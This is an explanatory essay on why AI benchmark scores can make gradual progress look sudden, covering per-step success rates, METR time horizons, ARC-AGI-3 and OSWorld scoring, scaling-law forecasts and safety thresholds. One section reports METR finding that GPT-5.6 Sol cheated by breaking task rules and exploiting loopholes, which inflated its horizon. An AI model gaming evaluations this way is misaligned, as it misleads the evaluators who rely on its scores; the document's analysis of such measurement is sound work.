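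The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. In the April 2026 results, published in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, completed 22 steps on average and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. If we counted only finished attempts, the newer model would appear to have an ability that the older one lacks, but the older model was already completing half the steps on average.

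A later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. If an attempt ends at its first failure, the formula gives these success rates per step:

| Version | Attempts finished | q | 95% range for q |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 3 of 10 | 0.963 | 0.919 to 0.987 |
| May | 6 of 10 | 0.984 | 0.959 to 0.996 |

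On these figures, the failure rate per step fell from 3.7% to 1.6%, a substantial improvement but less dramatic than a doubling of completed attacks suggests. The ranges overlap widely because ten attempts each is a very small sample. If both versions had a 45% chance of success on each attempt, their numbers of completed attacks would still differ by three or more about 26% of the time.

The assumption that an attempt ends at its first failure is doubtful. If it held, a q of 0.963 would give an average of about 18 completed steps, not 22, although with ten attempts that gap is only about one standard error. For Opus 4.6, an average of 16 steps implies a q of about 0.953, so it should have finished about two attempts in ten. It finished none, which would happen by chance about 9% of the time.

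AISI's results for different budgets are better evidence. The average number of steps completed kept rising as AISI let the models use more tokens, up to 100 million per attempt. If the first failure always ended an attempt, extra tokens would help only agents that had not yet failed. More likely, agents often try again after a setback, and some attempts end because the budget runs out. Steps also differ in difficulty. On AISI's other simulated network, the April version got stuck in one section and never finished. The values of q therefore summarize the completion rates conveniently, but they do not measure how reliably Mythos Preview performs a step.

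### METR's time horizon and the constant failure rate

Most tasks do not have a fixed number of steps, so the research group METR measures their length by how long people take to complete them. METR has AI agents attempt mostly software tasks, then fits a curve of success against the logarithm of human time. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that the horizon does not measure how long the agent runs. An agent with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in twenty minutes.

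Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. Its success rate on a task of length t then halves with every extra horizon h:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

This is q^n with minutes instead of steps, and it makes steady progress look sudden on any one long task. Take a task that needs eight hours of human work:

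| 50% time horizon | Success on the eight-hour task |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.4% |
| 2 hours | 6% |
| 4 hours | 25% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 71% |

AISI calculates from METR's results that the 80% horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. If the 50% horizon grows at that pace, the success rate on this task rises from almost zero to one half in about a year, with no change in the rate of progress.

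The formula can be tested because it fixes the ratio between horizons at different success rates. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR measured 15, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's method, reports that 80% horizons are generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas the formula predicts about three times. The gap was larger for Claude Opus 4.5 than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR originally estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but measured 27.

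One explanation is that an agent's failure rate falls as it gets further into a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Ord adopted this view in 2026. Ord had raised another explanation in a footnote to his original paper, which is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on every task, but its 50% horizon is 8 hours on half of the tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is about 90 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 20 minutes, a ratio of 4.5. Someone who saw only the combined curve might wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works through a task.

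Zhao proves that the usual curves cannot rule out a failure rate that rises during a task, however precisely METR measures them. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, succeeding at a task once would not make a second success at it more likely. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Differences between tasks are therefore large.

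Using these repeated attempts, Zhao finds no clear evidence that any model's failure rate falls during a task. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the rate appears to rise. In the newer data, the result depends on whether METR timed people on the tasks or estimated how long they would take. A rising rate could mean that mistakes build up, or just that long tasks are harder per minute than short ones. These findings are tentative because they depend on assumptions that can't be checked with METR's data. Zhao also says that AI assistants did much of the mathematics, though he checked the proofs himself.

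The differences between tasks matter more than the cause when judging whether capabilities jump. Under a constant failure rate, the horizon must grow about sevenfold for success on tasks of a given length to rise from 20% to 80%. Under METR's curve, it must grow about 25-fold if the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. If the horizon doubles every 4.2 months, the rise takes about 12 months in the first case and 20 in the second. The average over many tasks therefore rises more gradually than q^n predicts, though success on a single task may still rise abruptly.

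### One model with three time horizons

A time horizon also depends on what counts as success. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. Cheating means breaking the rules or exploiting loopholes in a task. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised it to over 270 hours.

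Leaving them out gave 71 hours. R&D World reports that the confidence interval for this figure ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because METR had to discard its data on several of the longest tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The largest is about 24 times the smallest, a gap equal to about 19 months of progress at the pace AISI calculated. Comparing Sol's highest figure with an older model's ordinary score would therefore show an enormous jump, mostly because of how cheating was counted.

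The 270-hour figure is also far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. AISI has a similar problem with its own time horizons, which come from separate, shorter cyber tasks. Only six of those tasks take people eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a low token limit. When a model no longer fails the longest tasks, the results give little evidence of where its success rate would start to fall. A small improvement can then produce a very large and uncertain increase in the horizon estimated from the fitted curve.

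### Squared scores and two set-ups on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple game-like environments in which nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, accepts an environment only if at least two of ten people can solve every level on first contact. Its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), sets out a score for efficiency as well as success:

level score = min(1.15, human actions / agent's actions)²

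The human number is how many actions a middle-ranking person took among those who completed the level. An agent that needs twice as many actions gets 25% for the level, and one that needs four times as many gets 6%. The foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human number, so a level finished just in time gets 4% and an unfinished one gets nothing. Later levels count for more. With five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15. An agent that completes only the first two levels, with twice the human number of actions, therefore scores (1 + 2) × 0.25 / 15, or 5%, although it has finished 40% of the levels.

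The score squares efficiency to penalize players that try everything until something works. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that this also penalizes unguided exploration, which an agent has to do when it does not know the goal. Squaring also makes progress look faster. Suppose an agent completes every level, at first using four times as many actions as a human, then twice as many, then the same number. Its efficiency rises from 25% to 50% to 100%, but its score rises from 6% to 25% to 100%.

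When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. The score was low partly because models were given no harness, which is additional software that helps a model keep track of its work or plan its moves. On a variant of one environment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers built using a few of the public environments. On another environment, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The foundation concludes that hand-built harnesses do not transfer reliably to new problems and keeps them off its official leaderboard.

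In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it selects, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

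Many news reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this comparison, which TNW had also made. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a very large rise, though squaring efficiency in the scoring may account for some of it. If both models had completed every level at an even pace, those scores would mean 28% and 79% of human efficiency, nearly a threefold gain instead of an eightfold one.

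TNW also reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The way a system stores its earlier work clearly has a large effect on scores in this test. But the result doesn't show that the harness alone produced the high score, because the same model made the decisions in both set-ups. Separating the harness's effect from the model's would also require running an older model in the adapter.

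### Finished tasks and partial credit on OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, tests agents on 108 office and professional tasks, such as filing an expenses claim using a bank statement, old emails and a policy document. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. The earlier OSWorld scored each task as a pass or a fail, so an agent that did nothing got the same zero as one that missed a final check. The designers found this too coarse for long tasks and added an average of 27 checkpoints per task.

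This gives every task a score s between 0 and 1. *RSIAgent* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a method for improving agents, writes the two overall results as:

partial = 100 × (average of s)

binary = 100 × (share of tasks with s = 1)

Two Claude models ran the test both with one action at a time and with several actions in a batch. Comparing the two rows for each model keeps the model constant:

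| Model and set-up | Binary | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, single actions | 13.9% | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, single actions | 18.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% |

With batching, Opus 4.7 completed nearly a third more tasks, but its partial score did not improve. Opus 4.8 instead gained more in partial credit than in completed tasks. On 108 tasks, a completion rate near 16% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so either model's gain in completed tasks could be due to chance. The table is much better evidence that the two scoring rules give very different results, since Opus 4.8 fails four tasks in five but earns more than half the available credit under partial scoring.

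The q^n formula cannot explain that gap. If each of 27 equally weighted checkpoints succeeded independently 54.8% of the time, the model would complete about one task in ten million, not one in five. Its successes must cluster, with some tasks almost entirely right and others mostly wrong. None of the models that XLANG Lab compared by task length completed a task that takes people longer than 163 minutes, though their partial scores stayed high on long tasks. XLANG Lab found that agents lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived partway through, and spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes.

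### When longer puzzles make an ability seem to vanish

If a fixed model faces longer and longer tasks, the same arithmetic produces a sudden fall instead of a sudden rise. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. An invented model that gets 99.9% of moves right would do as follows:

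| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 0.03% |

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models on this puzzle and three others in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They reported that models trained to reason at length did well on small puzzles but had a complete "accuracy collapse" beyond a certain size, which they took as a sign of basic limits in the models' reasoning. The table shows that a collapse can occur without any change in how well a model chooses its next move.

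Some replies blamed the test. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Lawsen objected that the longest solutions would not fit within the models' output limits, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so no answer could have passed. If a model needs ten tokens per move and has an output limit of 64,000 tokens, for example, it can fit the 4,095 moves for 12 disks but not the 8,191 for 13, so its score must fall to zero at 13 disks even if it never makes a mistake. Asking for a short program to generate the moves would avoid this limit, but it would measure a different skill, because the model would no longer have to carry out the moves itself.

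Sinha and colleagues offer another explanation. The models followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong, which they say suggests that the errors arose in carrying out the plan rather than in forming it. Their own experiment with running totals supports this, since models failed on long sums even though the prompt supplied the plan and all the necessary facts. Models did much better when they could write out their working. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps when it had to answer at once, while R1, its reasoning version, completed over 100.

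These results undermine the inference that a model cannot reason because its performance collapses, but they do not show that every failure is a measurement artifact. In the running-total experiment, the models did become less accurate per step as their mistakes accumulated. To tell the explanations apart, an evaluator would have to record where each solution first fails, check whether the model was close to its output limit, and remove any puzzle that cannot be solved.

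## What does this mean for forecasts, safety thresholds and published results?

If a graded score improves smoothly while the strict score stays at zero, a forecaster can in principle use the graded score and the p^L formula to predict when the strict score will rise. But small errors in the predicted loss lead to large errors in the predicted score. Suppose the answers are 50 tokens long and the forecaster expects a future model's loss per token to be 0.02. The formula then gives an exact-match score of 37%. If the loss turns out to be 0.03, a difference too small to see on most plots, the score is only 22%.

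### What OpenAI could and could not predict about GPT-4

OpenAI made a forecast of this kind before GPT-4 finished training. As OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes, its researchers predicted results on HumanEval, the set of programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. They measured each model's pass rate on each problem, meaning the share of its attempts that worked, and fitted this curve:

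−(average of log(pass rate)) = α × C^(−k)

C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. The researchers left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

The average logarithm of the pass rates is a graded score, but it does not determine the average pass rate. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, its average pass rate is 45.5%. A model that solves both problems 9.5% of the time has the same average logarithm but an average pass rate of 9.5%. Grouping problems of similar difficulty reduces this mismatch. The method also works only if every model solves every problem at least once in many attempts, so it cannot use problems that the small models never solve.

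OpenAI also named a task on which performance was hard to predict. Hindsight Neglect asks whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Scores had fallen as models grew, so extrapolating would have predicted a further fall, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### How often do scores follow a predictable curve?

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model*, skip the graded score and predict accuracy directly from training compute:

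−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

This formula has the same form as the exact-match formula but uses compute instead of parameters. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescale accuracy so that guessing scores zero. They argue that the usual method, which predicts a loss and then converts it to accuracy, compounds the errors from the two steps.

They tested the formula on twelve benchmarks, using models with up to 17 billion parameters. The average error was 2.0 points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But they fitted the curve only to results at least 5 points above chance, so it describes how scores rise once they are clearly above chance and has not been shown to predict when that rise will begin.

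Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found less encouraging results when they reanalysed another group's data on 46 tasks. Scores formed a straight line against a transformed version of the loss on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, were too noisy to read, or followed an S-shaped curve. The share of tasks that can be forecast may be somewhat higher than 39%, because S-shaped curves are regular too. Lourie and colleagues count them as irregular because it is hard to predict the rest of such a curve from its early part.

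The way the experiments were set up also affected the results. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's. The two groups used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group's models showed no trend only because their losses were too close together.

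So the good results of Krajewski and colleagues are compatible with the 39%. They kept the ratio of training text to model size fixed when they fitted this curve, chose popular benchmarks, and set aside scores near chance. Better scoring rules help with some of the remaining cases, but *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that they do not eliminate irregular scaling. On multiple-choice tests, for instance, a forecaster must also account for the probability of the wrong options, which Schaeffer and colleagues identified as the main obstacle.

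### Forecasting from models that still fail

The most useful forecast would be based on models that cannot do the task at all. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) made such a forecast in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* by giving weak models extra training on the task. They treat emergence as the point where scores, flat until then, start to rise as pretraining loss falls. Extra training moves this point towards weaker models, and more training examples move it further.

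Suppose the elbow is at a loss of 2.3 after 10,000 training examples, 2.2 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 100. If the pattern continues, it will be at 2.0 for a model that sees only ten examples in its prompt, and a forecaster can predict this before any model reaches that loss. Snell and colleagues did a more flexible version of this calculation by fitting a curve. They used saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters to predict the elbow, then checked the prediction against models with 7 and 13 billion.

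In van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, the researchers make the test easier instead of changing the model. One kind of hint shows the model the first part of a worked solution. Another shows the whole solution with some words hidden. A third lets a stronger model, which has seen the solution, influence each token. Accuracy rises smoothly with the strength of the hint, and a stronger hint has much the same effect as a larger model. This invented example shows how the method uses that pattern:

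| Model | No hint | Hint 0.25 | Hint 0.50 | Hint 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 10 times the compute | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% |

Both models might score zero on a short test without hints. With hints, the second row is the first row moved one column to the left, so ten times the compute reduces the hint needed for a given score by 0.25. The smallest model needs a hint of 0.75 to reach 50%, so a model with 1,000 times its compute should reach 50% with no hint.

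In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give a model an expert's solution and record how well it predicts each token. They combine these records into 80 possible scores, some of which give more weight to rare words or to places where the model's predictions are uncertain. They then extrapolate accuracy from early in one training run to its end.

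| Method | Models used for the forecast | Increase in compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training (Snell and colleagues) | At chance or nearly so | 4.3-fold on MMLU, 3.9-fold on GSM8K, 2.3-fold on CoLA, 1.9-fold on CommonsenseQA | Elbow within 0.1 of the true loss |
| Direct curve (Krajewski and colleagues) | At least 5 points above chance | Up to 6.7-fold | Average error of 2.0 points |
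| Expert solutions (Patel and colleagues) | Early copies of one 7-billion-parameter model | 18-fold | Average error of 2.4 points |
| Hints from a stronger model (van Adrichem and colleagues) | 0.5 to 2% on GSM8K | 1,000-fold | Error of less than 3 points |

The allowance of 0.1 in the first row is generous. Snell and colleagues also forecast when Meta's Llama 2 models would begin to solve APPS, a set of hard programming problems. They put the elbow 0.15 below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model and estimated that a model would need about 325 billion parameters to reach it. Nobody has been able to check that forecast, but it shows that a small drop in loss can require a much larger model.

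Forecasts based on loss were off by an average of 5.9 points, and those based on compute by 5.5. The method of Patel and colleagues halved the average error, but it had the smallest error on only five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA, a science test, it missed by 6.9 points while the compute forecast was almost exact. Patel and colleagues did not test it across model sizes or on agents. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead trains a neural network on the histories of many open models. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped curves.

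The hinting result is the most impressive of these because it covers a thousandfold increase, starting from models that score almost nothing. The largest model scored 25.9% on GSM8K, and an ordinary curve fitted to the same small models underpredicted that score by 13 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

The forecasting method needs a worked solution to every problem, and its best version also needs a stronger model that splits text into the same tokens. Only one of the five model families was designed for studying scale. The main comparisons also leave out cases in which every model in a family scored zero, because predicting another zero is trivial. Those cases matter a good deal to a safety team, since they would show how often the method predicts an ability that does not appear.

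### Two opposite errors in safety decisions

Developers and governments want to know when a model can do something dangerous, such as attacking a computer network without help. A misleading curve can lead them to make two errors.

One error is to mistake a jump caused by the scoring rule for a sudden change in the model. People may then look for the cause in the latest training run, even though the models had been improving for several generations. They may also conclude that dangerous abilities come without warning and that testing smaller models is pointless. And they will tend to underrate the previous model, which may already be in public use.

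The other error is to take a flat line at zero as proof that an ability is absent. Consider an invented family of agents on a task with 20 steps, all of which must succeed. The failure rate per step halves with each generation:

| Generation | Success per step | Success on the whole task | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 1.2% | 89% |
| Second | 90% | 12% | 27% |
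| Third | 95% | 36% | 1% |

An evaluator who made ten attempts with the first agent would probably report zero successes. But an attacker free to make 200 attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Two generations later, the agent would succeed on more than a third of attempts. The evaluator could have seen warning signs from the start in the record of individual steps.

Testers could make more attempts, but long tasks are expensive. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at AISI's simulated network attacks costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model. To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, testers need 299 attempts without a success. That would cost roughly $0.9 million to $1.5 million for one model on one task.

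A model can also score zero because testers put little effort into drawing out its ability. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) gives two forecasts for the start of 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software. It predicts a score of 54% for general-purpose agents with little such effort behind them and 87% for the best agents. The same model could fall above or below a safety threshold that ignores this gap.

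### Milestones within a task

On a long task such as AISI's 32-step attack, the average number of steps completed can show that a model is getting closer before it ever finishes. But an average can conceal where an agent fails, as two invented agents on a ten-step task show:

| | Agent with one weak step | Agent weak throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Success per step | 95%, but 2% on step five | 70% |
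| Average number of steps completed | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Success on the whole task | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| Success if a person does step five | 63% | 4% |

Both agents nearly always fail when working alone, and the first looks slightly worse on the strict score. With a little human help, the first agent becomes far more capable than the second. An evaluator can see this only by recording each step's success rate among the attempts that reached it, and by starting some attempts partway through.

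Van Adrichem and colleagues propose a test of this second kind, in which the evaluator replays part of a successful attempt and lets the model finish from there. They have not tried it on agents, but *Before They Can Solve* (2026) uses successful attempts for a related purpose. It studies base models, which have not yet had the later training that turns them into working agents and often cannot issue a valid command. The researchers used successful agents' records to rank ten base models, and the rankings agreed closely with how well the finished versions did on SWE-bench Verified. A developer can use such a ranking to decide which model to watch, but not to predict whether it will cross a particular threshold.

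Help from people matters in the other direction too, because many threats involve a person using a model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) is about harmful uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than without it. Measuring this takes large studies with human participants, which can last months, while new models appear much faster. The proposal is to estimate uplift for new models from their scores on public benchmarks:

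uplift ≈ β₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + β₂ × (score on benchmark 2) + …

The β values come from earlier studies of people using older models. The proposal is a first step with no track record, and the choice of scoring rule could make it fail. If scores on a benchmark stay at zero for three model generations, the benchmark adds nothing to the estimate, however close the models have come to success. Because the formula is meant to give early warning, graded scores would be better inputs.

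### What partial credit costs

Someone has to decide how much each milestone counts toward the score. Suppose a task has five milestones, and a person needs one hour for the first four combined and nine hours for the last. An agent that reaches the first four scores 80% if milestones count equally and 10% if they are weighted by human time. Neither weighting is wrong, but the agent would exceed a 50% threshold only under the first. *Measuring what Matters* uses the term content validity for whether a test's tasks represent all the important aspects of what it is meant to measure. A list of milestones can lack content validity if it has many entries for easy preparation and only one for the hard part.

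Partial credit can also reward progress that never leads to success. An agent may get better at the first steps of a plan that cannot work, so its partial-credit score rises while its success rate stays at zero. A rise in the partial-credit score is therefore a warning only if, in earlier models, that score rose before the success rate did.

Even a sensible graded score may fail this test. Van Adrichem and colleagues took seven weak models that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam and ranked them by how well they predicted the text of correct solutions. The rank correlation with the models' true scores was −0.05, no better than chance. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the correlation was 0.33. The models were hard to rank because they were very close in ability, but thresholds sometimes depend on such small differences.

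The third problem is that partial scores overstate usefulness. On OSWorld 2.0, an agent can fail four out of five office tasks and still earn more than half the credit. Scores based on expert solutions have a similar weakness, because at each step the model continues from the expert's correct text and never has to recover from its own mistakes.

If a safety threshold concerns finished attacks, a partial score is therefore a poor basis for declaring that a model has crossed it. Partial scores are better suited to deciding when to test again, how many attempts to run and when to start preparing safeguards. Snell and colleagues make a similar point about policy, where the score that matters may be inherently all-or-nothing.

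### Checks for a reported jump

Announcements usually give one number for the old model and one for the new. Readers can learn much more if the developer reports a strict and a graded score together. On a simulated bar exam for lawyers, OpenAI placed GPT-3.5 at about the 10th percentile of test takers and GPT-4 at about the 90th. Their scores were 213 and 298 out of 400. GPT-4 improved by about a fifth of the scale, but most human candidates score within that range, so it passed most of them. Both measures are accurate, but only the percentiles make the improvement look like a leap from incompetence to mastery.

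The number of questions and the error bars show whether chance could explain a difference in scores. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed benchmarks and found that error bars are often missing. Scores near zero need especially large samples. To rank seven models with AIME scores between 0.06% and 0.81%, van Adrichem and colleagues collected 4,096 attempts per problem from each model.

Repeated attempts at a task can reveal a small success rate that a single attempt would miss, as Hu and colleagues found with programming problems. Repeated training runs show whether one model was lucky. When van Adrichem and colleagues used one training run per model size, their hinted forecasts for GSM8K missed by 10.2 points on average. With three runs at nearly every size, the average error fell to 3.3 points.

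Testing intermediate models shows whether the rise between two releases was sudden or gradual. Outsiders often cannot do this. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute, so nobody outside the company could place it accurately on a scaling curve.

Developers should also choose the scoring rule before they see the results, because the best of many rules will look better than it is. Patel and colleagues measured this effect on their own 80 scores. When they picked the score that best matched the rankings of 18 models on six benchmarks, the average rank correlation was 0.62. When they picked it using only some of the benchmarks and models and tested it on the remaining benchmarks, the correlation fell to 0.54. For combinations of three scores, it fell from 0.88 to 0.78.

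Listing every task tried, including those on which performance stayed flat, protects against selective reporting of tasks. Publishing only the 18 regular curves that Lourie and colleagues found would make scaling look almost always predictable, and publishing only the sudden ones would give the opposite impression. Unpublished flat results are harder to count in an audit than missing error bars.

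Finally, published outputs let others re-score the answers and look for mistakes. Lourie and colleagues had to exclude one test of social reasoning because a widely used evaluation program had contained wrong answers for it. They could trace the error because the program and its history were public. Developers should also disclose any benchmark data used in training. GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM8K and GPT-3.5 scored 57.1%, but OpenAI notes that GPT-4's training data included part of the GSM8K training set, so some of the 35-point gap may come from training on those problems.

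### The checks applied to an invented announcement

The company, models and figures in this example are invented. A company announces a model that has "suddenly learned to repair broken spreadsheets". The old model repaired none of 20 spreadsheets, and the new one, trained with 20 times the compute, repaired nine. A repair counts only if the spreadsheet passes all 12 automatic checks.

The 95% interval is 0 to 17% for the old model and 23 to 68% for the new one. The intervals don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gain, though its size is very uncertain.

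An outside group then asks for the outputs, for three intermediate models and for ten attempts per spreadsheet. It compares the share of complete repairs with the share that the p^L formula predicts for 12 independent checks:

| Training compute | Checks passed | Predicted complete repairs | Measured complete repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (old model) | 75% | 3% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 80% | 7% | 6% |
| 4 | 85% | 14% | 15% |
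| 9 | 90% | 28% | 26% |
| 20 (new model) | 94% | 48% | 43% |

The old model could already repair a spreadsheet occasionally, and performance improved at every size in between. The measured figures are close to the predictions, so the strict scoring rule explains most of why the improvement looked sudden. If the share of checks passed had also jumped between two neighbouring models, the group would have had evidence of a sudden change in the models themselves.

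The company had not fixed its scoring rule in advance. If it had accepted 11 correct checks out of 12, the old model would have scored 16% and the new one 84%, according to the formula. The gain would have been larger, but nobody could have said the old model lacked the ability.

The company had tried 30 kinds of office task and announced the one with the largest rise. On 18 of the others, scores moved by less than 5 points. The outside group writes 60 new spreadsheet problems to remove the luck that comes with picking the best result. The old model solves 2 of them (3%) and the new one solves 24 (40%).

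The outputs also show that two of the 12 checks pass even if the agent leaves the file untouched, so an agent that does nothing gets 17% partial credit. Without those two checks, the old model's partial score falls from 75% to 70% and the new model's from 94% to 93%, but the predicted rates of complete repair hardly change.

A fair version of the announcement would state that complete repairs rose gradually from about 3% to about 40% as compute grew 20-fold, and that performance on most other office tasks barely improved. It would also make clear to customers that the new model still fails on more than half of the spreadsheets.
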